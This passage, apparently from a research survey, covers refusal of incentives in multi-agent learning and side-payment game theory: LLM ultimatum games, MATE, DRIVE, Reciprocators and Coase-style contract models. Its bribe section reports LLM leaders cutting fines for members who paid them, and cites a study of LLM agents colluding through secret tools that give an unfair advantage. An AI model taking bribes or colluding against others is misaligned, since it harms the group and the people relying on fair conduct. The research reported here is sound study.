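*Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents* (2025) describes a simulator called Light Society, whose agents are language models with profiles based on survey data. In a single round of the ultimatum game, the agents offered 41 out of 100 on average, close to what people offer. They were much more likely to refuse low offers than high ones.

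The resemblance is hard to interpret because the models' training data probably includes descriptions of the human experiments. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) separated recall of those experiments from response to incentives by changing the payoff for refusing. He gave 12 open-weight models, small enough to run on one consumer graphics card, a fixed series of offers from 10 to 50 out of 100 points. In the standard game, a refusal earned nothing, so a model maximizing its points should have accepted every offer. In the altered game, a refusal earned 40 points, so it should have refused every offer below 40.

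R1-Distill, the only model trained specifically for reasoning, was also the only one to set its threshold correctly in the altered game. It refused offers of 37 or less in over 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 or more. For some of the other models, the table gives the highest offer each regularly refused.

| Model | Refusing pays 0 | Refusing pays 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice | None | 37 |
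| Qwen3-14B | 25 | 33 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 30 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 33 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 50 | 45 |

Qwen3-32B began to refuse offers in the altered game, but only those up to 30, near the level at which people typically refuse. Gemma-2 refused nearly every offer in the standard game, where accepting always earned more, while Qwen3-8B accepted 10 even when refusing would have earned it 40. A model's refusals therefore may not reflect a comparison of payoffs at all. These are small models, and R1-Distill's result suggests that stronger reasoning may help, but one model is not enough to establish this.

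### Bribes

Refusing a bribe can be good for the group. Baltaji and Varshney (2026), in *When Transparency Backfires*, ran 4,320 games with two newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Each game had five players and 15 rounds. In each round, players received 10 points and could contribute to a common pool that benefited everyone. One player, the leader, could fine the others. In most versions, members could also offer the leader points, which the leader could accept or decline. If the leader declined, the member kept the points.

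Among members who contributed nothing, Luna's leaders gave much smaller fines to those who offered them points, even when the leader's instructions put the group's earnings first. The table shows results from games in which members could not see a record of offers and fines.

| Leader's instructions | Average fine without an offer | Average fine with an offer | Rise in contribution after the leader declined an offer |
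|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise own earnings | 7.7 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Also maximise group earnings | 2.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Put group earnings first | 2.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

The last column shows that refusal works by changing how members behave later. Members whose offers the leader declined contributed more in the next round. In at least 75% of cases, a member that made an offer and escaped a fine then made another offer and contributed nothing.

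A leader could end up with more points by declining a bribe. Each point in the pool returned between 0.3 and 0.7 points to every player, depending on the game, so an extra contribution of 2.9 is worth between 0.9 and 2 points to the leader. That may be more than the leader gave up by declining a bribe of 1. This comparison is rough because leaders chose which offers to decline, so the members they turned down may have differed from the rest. Fines may also have affected what those members did next.

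Haiku's members rarely offered the leader anything, and Haiku's leaders tended to impose larger fines on members who did. Group earnings still fell when leaders were told to maximise only their own earnings, partly because they imposed larger fines, so refusing bribes does not by itself make a group cooperate well.

Language models can also refuse an offer because of its wording. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (2026), agents could accept or decline a secret tool that would give them an unfair advantage over others. Whether they refused depended more on how the offer was worded than on what the tool did. The tool worked only if both partners agreed to use it, so one model that tended to refuse could block most of the alliances other models wanted.

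### What counts as a reward for a language model?

The definition of refusal assumes that an incentive is worth something to the recipient. This is true by construction for a LIO agent, because its learning rule makes it seek whatever the reward formula contains. A language model playing for points has no such formula while it plays. Perrault and Wilder (2026) argue in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* that it is unclear what models want, and that researchers should not assume that incentives that work on people also work on models. For example, experimenters often pay human subjects, but models cannot receive money and might not want it.

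Perrault and Wilder consider several substitutes, one of which is to rely on a model's willingness to play a role. In their simulated environment, each model must pay 10 credits per round for its upkeep and is shut down if its balance falls below zero. A model that turns down credits risks being shut down, but only within the story, and it may not act as though that matters. They also warn that changes in framing can greatly alter what current models do, which fits the finding that refusals depend on the wording of an offer.

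Another option is to reward a model with tasks it seems to prefer. A third is to train a model to value a made-up currency, which is closest to a LIO agent's situation because training would give the model a consistent reason to want the payment. An experimenter could then let the model refuse payments and see whether further training makes it accept more of them, as weak dominance predicts, or teaches it to hold out for better offers.

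## Rejection as a reply to the other agent

The reject-reward action in Chelărescu's thesis silently discards payments. In Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), rejection is instead a reply that lowers the giver's own reward. Phan, Sommer and colleagues first presented MATE in 2022 and describe it in *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2024).

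### Requests and responses

MATE agents exchange tokens of a fixed value x, which is 1 by default. After every action, each agent tests whether its situation has at least held steady. In the main version, MATE-TD, the test is:

improvement(r) = r + γ · V(next state) − V(current state)

Here r is a reward and V is the agent's learned estimate of its return from a state. A positive result means the agent is doing better than it expected. A simpler version, MATE-rew, compares r with the average of the agent's earlier rewards.

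The exchange has two phases:

1. **Request.** If improvement(r) ≥ 0 for its environment reward r, the agent sends a token worth x to all its neighbours, as a kind of thanks.
2. **Response.** Each recipient adds the token to its own environment reward and repeats the test. If improvement(r + x) ≥ 0, it accepts and sends back +x. Otherwise it rejects and sends back −x.

Each agent then learns from:

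total reward = r + largest token received + smallest response received

Either term is 0 if nothing arrives. Because only the smallest response counts, a single rejection outweighs any number of acceptances.

The recipient keeps the token whether it accepts or rejects. With two agents, one request has these effects:

| Response | Giver | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | +x | +x |
| Reject | −x | +x |

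An agent that rejects a request in MATE therefore still receives the incentive, so its rejection isn't a refusal in the sense used so far. It works more like a fine that compensates the recipient. A rejected request moves x from the requester to the recipient, while an accepted one creates 2x of new reward.

### A worked exchange

Suppose two MATE-TD agents in the prisoner's dilemma have cooperated for a long time without tokens, so each expects −1 per round. With γ = 0.95, V is −20 and improvement(r) equals r + 1. Agent A now defects while B cooperates, and the token is worth 1.

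1. A gets 0 and its test gives 1, so it sends a token. B gets −3 and its test gives −2, so it sends none.
2. B repeats the test with the token included. The result is −3 + 1 + 1 = −1, so it rejects.
3. A ends with 0 − 1 = −1, and B with −3 + 1 = −2.

A has gained nothing by defecting, since it would also have got −1 by cooperating.

A larger token would have the opposite effect. If it were worth 2, B's test would give exactly 0 and B would accept. A would end with 2 and B with −1, so the exchange would reward A for exploiting B.

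B would also accept a token of 1 if it had come to expect −2 per round. It compares the outcome with what it expects, not with what it could get by staying out of the exchange. An agent whose expectations have fallen after repeated poor treatment may therefore stop rejecting it.

### How tokens change the dilemma

Altmann and colleagues summarise MATE's effect on the prisoner's dilemma in a payoff table. They assume that cooperators accept each other's tokens, that the victim of a lone defector rejects its token, and that two defectors exchange none. With a token of 1, the payoffs are:

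| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1, 1 | −2, −1 |
| A defects | −1, −2 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now never worse than defecting. In general, this requires:

x ≥ max(P − S, (T − R)/3)

The default token of 1 is the smallest that meets this condition here.

Against a cooperator, cooperating brings 2 more than defecting, and only half of that difference comes from rejection. If rejection carried no fine, a lone defector would get 0 instead of −1, and cooperating would still be better by 1.

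However, the payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation may not last. The agents learn V from their total rewards, tokens included, but use only their environment reward to decide whether to send a request. Once they expect 1 per round, an environment reward of −1 fails the test, and they stop sending tokens until their expectations fall again. Meanwhile, only the fine deters defection, and with a token of 1, the fine just cancels the gain from defecting.

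### Tests in three games

Phan and colleagues compared MATE with LIO, two forms of gifting, and naive learners, which exchange nothing. They ran each of these methods 20 times. They also included published results for LOLA, a method that calculates how an agent's behaviour will affect its opponent's next learning step.

One of their games, Coin, takes place on a small grid where coins appear in the agents' colours. An agent gets +1 for collecting any coin, but if the coin is in another agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. The share of coins that agents collect in their own colour therefore measures cooperation. Harvest is an apple-gathering game like Lupu and Precup's.

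| Game | Agents | MATE-TD | Other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated prisoner's dilemma | 2 | Among the highest total rewards | LIO and LOLA did about as well; gifting and naive learning ended in mutual defection |
| Coin | 2 and 4 | Highest total reward and share of own coins | LIO came second in total reward |
| Harvest | 6 | About the same total reward as the others | Little difference |
| Harvest | 12 | Highest total reward, with no later decline | LIO, gifting and naive learning improved, then declined |

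The LIO result for the prisoner's dilemma comes from Yang and colleagues' paper, not from a new run. In two-agent Coin, one LIO agent apparently collected most of the coins and rewarded the other for staying away.

MATE-rew uses the same tokens and the same fine as MATE-TD, but it ended in mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma and got the lowest total reward of any learning method in twelve-agent Harvest. Agents therefore need a good way to judge what to reject, as well as the ability to punish by rejecting, and MATE-rew doesn't take the future into account.

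Later tests by teams that included some of the same researchers were less consistently favourable. In *MEDIATE*, Altmann, Winter and colleagues (2024) ran eight trials of each method. Their MEDIATE method extends MATE by having agents adjust the size of their tokens during training. The table includes the better of MEDIATE's two versions in the first and third tests.

| Method | Own coins, 2 agents, smaller rewards | Own coins, 6 agents | Total reward, Harvest |
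|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learning | 50% | 16% | 1,220 |
| LIO | 69% | 17% | 1,192 |
| MATE | 69% | 39% | 1,177 |
| MEDIATE | 97% | 41% | 1,232 |

MATE clearly helped in six-agent Coin, where LIO did little better than chance. In Harvest, it did slightly worse than naive learning.

*Emergent Cooperation in Quantum Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Using Communication* (Kölle, Hager and colleagues, 2026) tested MATE with a different learning rule, in which agents used simulated quantum circuits to estimate the value of each action instead of adjusting a policy directly. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, MATE-TD reached mutual cooperation more than 87% of the time over 15 runs, while agents with zero-sum gifts ended up defecting. MATE's success in this game therefore doesn't depend on policy gradients.

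### Broken rules and lost messages

Phan and colleagues also made one agent break the protocol. In four-agent Coin, cooperation fell most when that agent took no part in the exchange. Total reward was lower than with LIO when the agent sent no requests but still received tokens and responded to them, and slightly higher than with LIO when it sent requests but ignored the responses, and so escaped the fine. All three groups still did better than naive learners. In twelve-agent Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those nearby, none of the deviations made a difference.

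The experiment forced these deviations on the agent, so it does not show whether a selfish agent would choose them. In the payoff table above, a lone defector that sends no request avoids the fine and gets 0. An agent that cooperates and takes part gets 1, so the newly created tokens give it a reason to follow the rules.

In another test, sending a request, receiving it, sending a response and receiving that response could each fail with the same probability. Harvest results held up well until this probability reached 80%. Coin results began to worsen at 10%, though MATE agents still collected their own coins at least half the time at every failure rate, compared with 25% by chance.

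This result also suggests that rejection can't explain all of MATE's success. At an 80% failure rate, if the four steps fail independently, a response reaches the giver with probability (1 − 0.8)⁴, or about once in 600 attempts. Cooperation in Coin remained well above chance even though hardly any rejections could have reached the agents they were meant to punish.

### The size of the token

Phan and colleagues tried tokens from 0.25 to 4. In four-agent Coin, only a token of 1 worked well. With any other size, total reward was lower than with LIO or even random play, though still higher than with naive learning. When tokens were larger than 1, a single agent often "bribed" the others to move away and collected the coins itself. This fits the worked exchange, where the victim accepted being exploited in return for a token of 2.

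Harvest was less sensitive to token size, and tokens of 0.5, 1 and 2 all worked well. A token of 0.25 was too small to compensate agents for leaving apples to regrow. With a token of 4, agents could earn more by rewarding each other for doing nothing than by gathering apples.

Unequal tokens cause a further problem. In two-agent Coin, cooperation was highest when both agents used tokens of 1 or both used tokens of 2, and it fell as the difference between their tokens grew. *MEDIATE* describes the result as "a manipulative form of cooperation", because the agent with the larger token has more influence. To address this, MEDIATE has agents average their tokens while keeping each agent's own value private.

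### Replying with a number

DRIVE, short for Dynamic Reward Incentives for Variable Exchange, is the method by Altmann and colleagues that copes with changes in the scale of rewards. It removes both the fixed token and the choice between accepting and rejecting. An agent whose situation has improved sends its neighbours the reward it just received. Each neighbour replies with a difference:

Δ = recipient's average reward so far − giver's latest reward

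With two agents and one request, the giver's reward changes by +Δ and the recipient's by −Δ. If A defects after a long period of cooperation, B's average is about −1, so Δ is −1 − 0 = −1. A ends with −1 and B with −2, as in the MATE exchange. If A keeps defecting, B's average falls towards −3. A then ends with −3 and B with 0, which swaps their payoffs and makes cooperating the better choice whatever the other agent does.

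The reply gives more information than a rejection because it includes how far behind the recipient is. It also scales with the rewards. If every payoff is multiplied by four, so is Δ, whereas a MATE token of 1 becomes too small. With more than two neighbours, each agent uses the lowest Δ it receives, so one badly treated neighbour is enough to penalise the agent.

When rewards stayed the same, DRIVE and MATE performed about equally well. DRIVE maintained cooperation when rewards grew steadily, shrank, jumped in steps or rose and fell, apart from brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE withstood only steady growth, and only in Harvest. In some of the other tests, it did worse than naive learning.

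DRIVE's weakness is that a defector must start the exchange that penalises it. In the prisoner's dilemma, a persistent defector that reports its reward ends with −3, while one that doesn't report it keeps 0. Mutual cooperation gives each agent −1, so a selfish agent that could choose whether to report would defect and stay silent. Altmann and colleagues argue that a silent agent also loses the benefits of the exchange. But two cooperators with equal rewards gain nothing from the exchange, because Δ is zero.

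### Answering in kind

The Reciprocators mentioned earlier need neither tokens nor a reject action. They reward and punish other agents through their ordinary actions in the game. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* defines the influence of one agent's action on another as the difference it makes to the other's expected return, compared with the average over the actions the first agent might have taken. A Reciprocator's running balance with its partner changes at each step:

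new balance = old balance + partner's influence on it − its influence on partner

Its extra reward at that step is:

extra reward = old balance · its influence on partner

Suppose each agent in the prisoner's dilemma usually cooperates half the time, and only immediate rewards count. If the Reciprocator cooperates and its partner defects, the Reciprocator gets −3 instead of an average of −2, so its partner's influence on it is −1. Its own influence on the partner is +1, because the partner gets 0 instead of an average of −1. The balance is now −1 − 1 = −2.

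In the next round, defecting would have an influence of −1 on the partner, so it would earn the Reciprocator an extra reward of (−2) · (−1) = 2. Cooperating would earn it −2. If the Reciprocator defects and the partner cooperates, the balance returns to zero.

To test resistance to exploitation, the researchers paired several kinds of agents with MFOS, a method that learns how its opponents learn by practising over many complete training runs. The table shows average rewards, where mutual cooperation gives −1 and mutual defection −2.

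| Opponent of MFOS | Opponent's reward | MFOS's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.88 | −0.65 |
| Reciprocator | −1.06 | −0.98 |

MFOS gained a large advantage over the naive learner but only a small one over the Reciprocator. A Reciprocator and a naive learner cooperated almost fully with each other, with rewards of −1.03 and −1.06, whereas two naive learners got −1.98 each.

Reciprocators update their estimates of normal behaviour slowly, using data from several past episodes. Otherwise, an exploiter could gradually shift those estimates. MATE's test is open to the same manipulation, because its recipients compare each outcome with their current expectations.

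The method has drawbacks. Reciprocators need to observe the other agents' rewards, and the researchers set the weight of the extra reward by hand. Cooperation can also rise and fall in cycles. As a naive partner becomes predictable, its measured influence shrinks towards zero, so the Reciprocator loses its incentive to reciprocate and starts to exploit the partner. The partner then defects more often, which restores the balance and eventually the cooperation.

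### Is rejection what makes the difference?

Reciprocators can sustain cooperation by responding to how others treat them, even with no way to reject anything. In MATE, a rejection can serve as such a response. Neither result isolates the effect of rejection. The most direct test would be to run MATE with the fine set to zero and everything else unchanged, but Phan and colleagues do not report this. They tested an agent that ignored responses, but this removed the rewards for accepted requests as well as the fines for rejected ones.

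MATE may also succeed because its tokens add new reward to the game. Givers lose nothing by sending tokens, and each agent can gain up to 2 per step from the exchange. In twelve-agent Harvest, that could total 24 per step, while an apple is worth 1. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that this changes the game the agents are playing. They exclude tokens when measuring total reward, so the cooperation they report is real, but it may depend on rewards that would not exist if tokens were deducted from the giver's own reward.

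Creating reward is not strictly necessary in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose accepted tokens had no effect, and a rejection moved 1.5 from the giver to the recipient. Two cooperators would get −1 each, and if only one agent defected, both would get −1.5. These are the same payoffs as under the earlier contract, in which a defector owes the other agent 1.5. But the defector would have to be bound to send the request that leads to its fine.

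MATE also uses a hand-written acceptance rule. The agents learn the value estimates that the rule uses, but not when to reject, so MATE does not show that they could discover useful rejections on their own. Discovering them might be easier in MATE than in a scheme where refusing a payment means giving it up, since agents in such a scheme will drift towards accepting. A MATE recipient keeps the token either way, so if it could choose its response, rejecting would not reduce its reward in that step.

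## Two agents who may reject each other's binding offers

A LIO agent can cut its payments once the recipient has formed a habit, but a giver that has made a binding offer cannot. Even so, binding offers do not guarantee cooperation. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people with clear rights and no bargaining costs will reach an efficient outcome through contracts, since any waste leaves room for a deal that would benefit everyone. Later economists examined this idea in models whose players are fully rational, know all the payoffs and can enforce any promise. In these models, two players can still fail to cooperate, and a right to refuse offers helps them only under certain rules.

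### When every offer takes effect

Jackson and Wilkie (2000), in *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, study a game with two stages. The players first announce, all at the same time, what they will pay each other for every possible combination of actions. They then choose their actions, knowing all the promises. If x is the combination they choose, player i ends up with:

payoff of i = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ (pⱼᵢ(x) − pᵢⱼ(x))

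Here vᵢ(x) is i's payoff in the original game and pᵢⱼ(x) is what i has promised to pay j if x occurs. Promises cannot be negative, and every promise takes effect.

Their main example is a public good that two people can pay for. The first contribution is worth 4 to each of them and the second is worth 3, while contributing costs 5. Contributing is cooperation, and the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma:

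| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

An obvious remedy, which Guttman described in 1978, is for each player to promise to pay the other player 2 for cooperating. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each still gets 2. A player who defects alone pays 2 and is left with 2, so neither player gains by defecting.

The trouble is that a player can do better with a different promise. Suppose B has promised A 2 for cooperating. A now promises B 1.1 for each contribution that either of them makes, including A's own. The payoffs become:

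| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 1.8, 2.2 | −0.1, 3.1 |
| A defects | 2.9, 0.1 | 0, 0 |

A promises to pay B if A itself cooperates, which returns part of the reward B offered for that cooperation. This commits A to defecting, because A now does better by defecting whatever B does. B knows this and cooperates, because doing so gains it 0.1. A gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls from 4 to 3.

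Guttman's players could not do this, because they could pay only in proportion to what the other player contributed. The subjects in Andreoni and Varian's experiment faced a similar limit.

### How much a player can secure alone

Jackson and Wilkie call an outcome *supportable* if the two-stage game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which that outcome occurs and players do not randomise over promises. They determine which outcomes are supportable using each player's *solo payoff*, which is what the player could secure if it were the only one making offers. If its offers leave several equilibria, they count the one that is worst for that player.

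In the public good game, A could offer B just over 1 to cooperate while A defects. That barely compensates B for getting −1 instead of 0. It leaves A with almost 3, so each player's solo payoff is 3.

With two players, an outcome is supportable only if each gets at least its solo payoff, because each player can always cancel the other's promises by promising the same sums back and then add its own best offers. In this game the solo payoffs add up to 6, but mutual cooperation yields a total of only 4, so no efficient outcome is supportable, however the players divide the 4. The only equilibria are inefficient ones in which players choose their promises at random.

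Not every prisoner's dilemma fails this test. In the notation used earlier, a lone defector gets T and must pay its partner P − S to keep it cooperating. It therefore secures T − (P − S), and it has no reason to upset mutual cooperation if this is at most R. Applied to a dilemma in which mutual cooperation is efficient, Jackson and Wilkie's full condition for supporting R each comes down to:

T − R ≤ P − S

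Cooperation is supportable only if greed does not exceed fear. In the public good game, greed is 2 and fear is 1, so cooperation is not supportable. Jackson and Wilkie also describe a dilemma where mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each 1, and a lone defector gets 4 while its victim gets 0. Greed and fear are then both 1, and cooperation is supportable. The same is true of the dilemma that Yang and colleagues used to test LIO. A lone defector there would have to pay its partner 1 to keep it cooperating, which would leave the defector with −1, the same as it gets from mutual cooperation.

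The conflict also disappears when only one player's actions affect the other, as in the job example. The player who benefits from the work then does best by offering just enough to get the efficient amount done.

Jackson and Wilkie argue that the order of offers matters little, as long as each player can answer the other's. *Alternate contracts for side payments* finds that timing matters somewhat more, because two players who take turns making binding offers can sustain a certain type of efficient outcome more often than two who announce their offers at the same time.

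### Refusal that ignores the offer

Jackson and Wilkie saw no need for a separate right to refuse, because a player who does not want a payment can promise to send it back. With Yamada's acceptance variable, the payoff becomes:

payoff of i = vᵢ(x) + Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ(x) · pⱼᵢ(x) − zⱼᵢ(x) · pᵢⱼ(x))

As before, zᵢⱼ is 1 if i accepts j's payment and 0 if i refuses it, and a refused payment stays with the giver.

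In the simplest version of Yamada's model, each player makes a binding choice to accept or refuse the other's offer before knowing how much the other has promised. He uses the public good payoffs to show that this kind of refusal does not restore cooperation.

Under any agreement in which both players cooperate and divide the 4 between them, at least one player, say A, gets 2 or less.

1. A would get 4 by defecting while B cooperates. The agreement can deter this only if A has promised to pay B at least 2 in that event, and only if B has committed itself to accepting the payment. Otherwise A would defect and keep the 4.
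2. A now changes its announcements. It refuses everything B has promised, and it promises B just 1.5, payable only if A defects while B cooperates.
3. B's acceptance is already fixed, so the 1.5 takes effect.

The players then face these payoffs:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | −1, 4 |
| A defects | 2.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 |

B had agreed to accept a penalty large enough to stop A from defecting. A replaced it with a smaller payment that is just enough to keep B cooperating. Defecting is then better for A whatever B does, and B cooperates because it gets 0.5 instead of 0. A ends up with 2.5, more than it got from the agreement, so the agreement was not an equilibrium.

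B is still better off than under mutual defection, so A has not exploited B. But the outcome is less efficient, because the players now share 3 instead of 4. The right to refuse made A's manoeuvre easier, because A no longer had to send B's payments back.

### Refusal that responds to the offer

When Yamada lets acceptance depend on the promised payments, a player can commit to accepting only one offer and refusing all others. With two players, every efficient outcome can then be supported under a mild condition: for each player, the original game must have an equilibrium in which neither player randomises and that player gets no more than its agreed payoff.

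His proof uses a simple pair of promises. Let uᵢ be player i's agreed payoff, payments included. Then:

promise of i = max(0, vᵢ(x) − uᵢ) if the other player takes its agreed action, and 0 otherwise

Each player thus promises to hand over anything it earns above its agreed payoff, as long as the other keeps its side of the deal. Each accepts the other's promise only if it is exactly the one they agreed on. If the players agree on 2 each in the public good game, a lone defector earns 4 and owes the other player 4 − 2 = 2. The table shows what A can expect from each way of keeping or breaking this agreement before play.

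| A's announcements | What follows | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its promise, accepts B's | Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| Keeps its promise, refuses B's | A defects, B cooperates | 2 | 1 |
| Changes its promise, accepts B's | A cooperates, B defects | 1 | 2 |
| Changes its promise, refuses B's | Both defect | 0 | 0 |

The offer of 1.5 that broke the earlier agreement is now useless, because B refuses it. A cannot get more than 2 in any row.

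The second row shows a weakness, however, because A can refuse B's promise and lower B's payoff by 1 without lowering its own. A has no incentive to refuse, so the equilibrium holds, but a learning agent would also have no incentive to accept. A larger penalty fixes this. If a lone defector owed 2.5, A would average only 1 after refusing B's promise, and about 1.7 after changing its own promise while accepting B's.

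With a penalty of 2.5, a lone defector and its victim each end up with 1.5, as they would if they split their total equally after every combination of actions. Jackson and Wilkie suggest such a split to protect an agreement from later offers, since both players then want the same outcome and neither can gain by influencing the other. Li and Schweinzer, in *Efficiency in strategic form games* (2013), study a family of sharing rules that includes the equal split. One player proposes a rule, and if anyone rejects it, they all play the original game. A player may reject equal sharing when the players start from unequal positions. For example, a player that would get 5 in the original game will not accept half of a total of 8.

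### Refusal as a commitment

Yamada's result depends on B being bound by its own rule for refusing. Suppose instead that A has refused everything from B, and that B can see A's offer of 1.5 before deciding whether to accept it. Accepting would bring B 0.5 and refusing would bring it 0, so B would accept. The offer fails in Yamada's model only because B committed to refusing it before knowing what A would offer. The recipient in the job example made the same kind of commitment when it bound itself to refuse anything below 9.

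An acceptance rule therefore restores cooperation if it distinguishes between offers and the recipient cannot abandon it when a worse offer arrives. Chelărescu's reject-reward action probably had neither property. Yamada's counterexample still does not explain why cooperation failed in Chelărescu's experiment, because LIO's incentives are not binding offers and its agents do not calculate equilibria. But the comparison suggests that a more informative test would let agents see an offer before they answer it.

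### One equilibrium among many

A supportable outcome need not be the only equilibrium outcome, or the one that players would reach.

If both players promise nothing and refuse everything, neither can change the outcome alone, because the other will refuse any new offer. Mutual defection is therefore always an equilibrium of the public good game once players can refuse. It is not an equilibrium in Jackson and Wilkie's version, where players cannot refuse, because either player could gain almost 3 by offering the other slightly more than 1 for cooperating. The right to refuse makes efficient cooperation possible in this game, but it can also leave the players with no deal.

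Refusal can protect a good outcome in the same way. In another of Jackson and Wilkie's games, each player has three actions. If both choose their first action, each gets 2. If both choose their second, A gets 3 and B gets 0, and if both choose their third, B gets 3 and A gets 0. Every other combination gives both players 0. Both choosing their first action is an efficient equilibrium, but it is no longer one when every offer takes effect. A can commit itself to its second action by promising B a large sum if A does anything else, then offer B a small payment to choose its second action too. B can do the same with the third. If both players refuse all offers, these promises have no effect and the efficient equilibrium remains.

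The condition on payoffs also does not always protect players from exploitation. Consider a game in which two players get 2 each if both go left, 1 each if both go right, and 0 otherwise. Both going left and both going right are equilibria. Yamada's theorem then allows an agreement under which both go left and B pays A 1, so that A gets 3 and B gets 1. B cannot improve on this, because A would respond to any change in B's promise by refusing it and going right, which also leaves B with 1. If the two would have gone left without negotiating, B is exploited, since it ends up with 1 less by taking part. This cannot happen when every offer takes effect, because B can then make offers that leave both going left as the only equilibrium, which makes its solo payoff 2.

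### Beyond two players

Yamada obtains a similar result for any number of players by adding promises that lapse if anyone refuses any payment. The condition is slightly weaker, because players may randomise in the equilibrium that gives a player no more than its agreed payoff.

This version also supports inefficient outcomes, as long as everyone gets at least as much as in some equilibrium of the original game. In the public good game, it supports an arrangement in which A defects, B cooperates and A pays B 1.5, giving A a payoff of 2.5 and B a payoff of 0.5. Yamada left open whether simpler contracts would be enough for larger groups. Watson (2024), in *Contractual Chains*, has since found a contracting procedure that supports efficient equilibria when a network limits which pairs of players can contract with each other.

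Jackson and Wilkie had already found that larger groups can often cooperate without any right to refuse. A player can commit itself not to defect by promising to pay each of the others a large sum M if it defects. With two players, the other can cancel this commitment by promising to pay M back, but with three, a player would have to pay back 2M to cancel it while receiving only M. Two players can therefore cooperate by bringing in a third who takes no action and receives the penalties.

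Such promises may be more than the players could pay. Yamada's agreements still work when no player may promise more than it earns in the game itself, provided the agreed payoffs are not negative. A lone defector in the public good game earns 4, so it can pay a penalty of 2.

### A contract that both must sign

Instead of exchanging separate promises, players can negotiate a single contract. Ellingsen and Paltseva (2016), in *Confining the Coase Theorem*, model this as a sequence of steps:

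1. Each player decides whether to take part in the negotiations. In a second version of the model, everyone must.
2. Those who take part propose contracts, which specify payments for each combination of actions.
3. Each of them decides independently which proposals to sign. A contract becomes binding only if everyone who might pay or receive money under it has signed.
4. The players play the original game, with any payments that the signed contracts require.

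A player can now refuse a contract after seeing it, but refusing cancels both players' obligations. Player A therefore cannot retain the promises it likes while replacing its own penalty with a smaller one, as it did in Yamada's counterexample.

Signing brings a difficulty of its own. Suppose the only proposal is a contract that leads both players in the public good game to cooperate. The decision to sign then has these payoffs:

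| | B signs | B does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| A signs | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A does not sign | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The game has an equilibrium in which both players sign and a bad one in which neither does. Subgame perfection does not rule out the bad equilibrium, because one signature has no effect and so neither player can gain by signing alone.

Ellingsen and Paltseva exclude it with a stricter requirement called *consistent equilibrium*, which Bernheim and Ray introduced in 1989. It works backwards from the end of the game. At the last step, it discards any equilibrium that is worse for the players than another equilibrium of that step. At each earlier step, it considers only equilibria in which players expect one of the remaining outcomes to follow, and again discards the worse ones. In the table, both players prefer signing to not signing, so only the equilibrium in which both sign remains.

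Ellingsen and Paltseva find that with two players, all consistent equilibria are efficient, whether or not the players can stay out of the negotiations. This is stronger than Yamada's result that an efficient equilibrium exists. An inefficient contract is unstable under their consistency requirement, because either player could propose one that benefits both and expect both to sign it. A player also gains nothing by staying away, since a contract needs both signatures and the other player has nobody else to contract with. In larger groups, a player may gain by staying out while the others contract among themselves.

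The efficiency comes partly from the requirement itself, which Okada (2018), in *Non-cooperative Bargaining for Side Payments Contract*, describes as strong. It assumes that players never settle on an equilibrium that is worse for both of them, with no account of how they avoid it. Learners often do settle on one, as in most runs of the Stag Hunt. The signing decision above is easier, though, because hunting alone brings a loss and signing alone does not. A learner that sometimes meets a willing partner would gradually learn to sign. If there are several contracts, each better for a different player, the two learners may not learn to sign the same one.

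### How refusal divides the gain

A right to refuse can matter even when two players would reach an efficient outcome without it. Okada illustrates this with Coase's example of a steel mill that harms a nearby laundry. If the mill produces an amount x between 0 and 1, the payoffs are:

mill: 1 − (1 − x)²

laundry: 1 − x

Left to itself, the mill produces x = 1 and gets a payoff of 1, while the laundry gets 0. Their total payoff is highest at x = 0.5, where the mill gets 0.75 and the laundry gets 0.5, a joint gain of 0.25.

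When every offer takes effect, the laundry offers to pay 0.25 if the mill produces 0.5. The mill ends up with 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, the same as before, which satisfies its participation constraint. The laundry keeps the whole gain.

In each round of Okada's model, a randomly selected player proposes a contract, which requires everyone's consent. If the other player refuses, a new round usually begins, but with a small probability ε negotiations end and the mill chooses its own output. Okada finds that in equilibria where players behave the same way in every round, each player's expected share of the gain equals its chance of being the proposer. If both are equally likely to propose, they split the gain equally on average, which leaves the mill with 1.125 and the laundry with 0.125.

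The threat to refuse is credible here because an agent that refuses can still expect to gain something. Suppose ε is 0.1 and it is the laundry's turn to propose. If the mill refuses, it has a 90% chance of another round, in which it gains 0.125 on average, so it will refuse any contract that gives it a gain of less than 0.9 · 0.125 = 0.1125. The laundry knows this and offers exactly that much. When the mill proposes, it offers the laundry the same gain and keeps 0.1375 for itself.

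If the laundry made 80% of the proposals, the mill's average gain would fall to 0.05. If the laundry made all of them, the mill would gain nothing. It could still refuse every offer, but waiting would not help because the next offer would also come from the laundry.

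## More than two agents and the gain from staying out

When only two agents negotiate, one that refuses an agreement gives up whatever it would have gained from it. In a larger group, an agent can refuse and still benefit from what the others provide. Suppose six harvesters in a game like Cleanup could jointly give some of their reward to a seventh agent for cleaning the river. A harvester that declines to contribute loses nothing as long as the other five go ahead, because every harvester can collect the apples that grow.

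Refusal can also be worth less in larger groups. If an agent's payoff from refusing falls as others accept, it can end up with little reason to refuse.

### The Coase theorem and voluntary agreement

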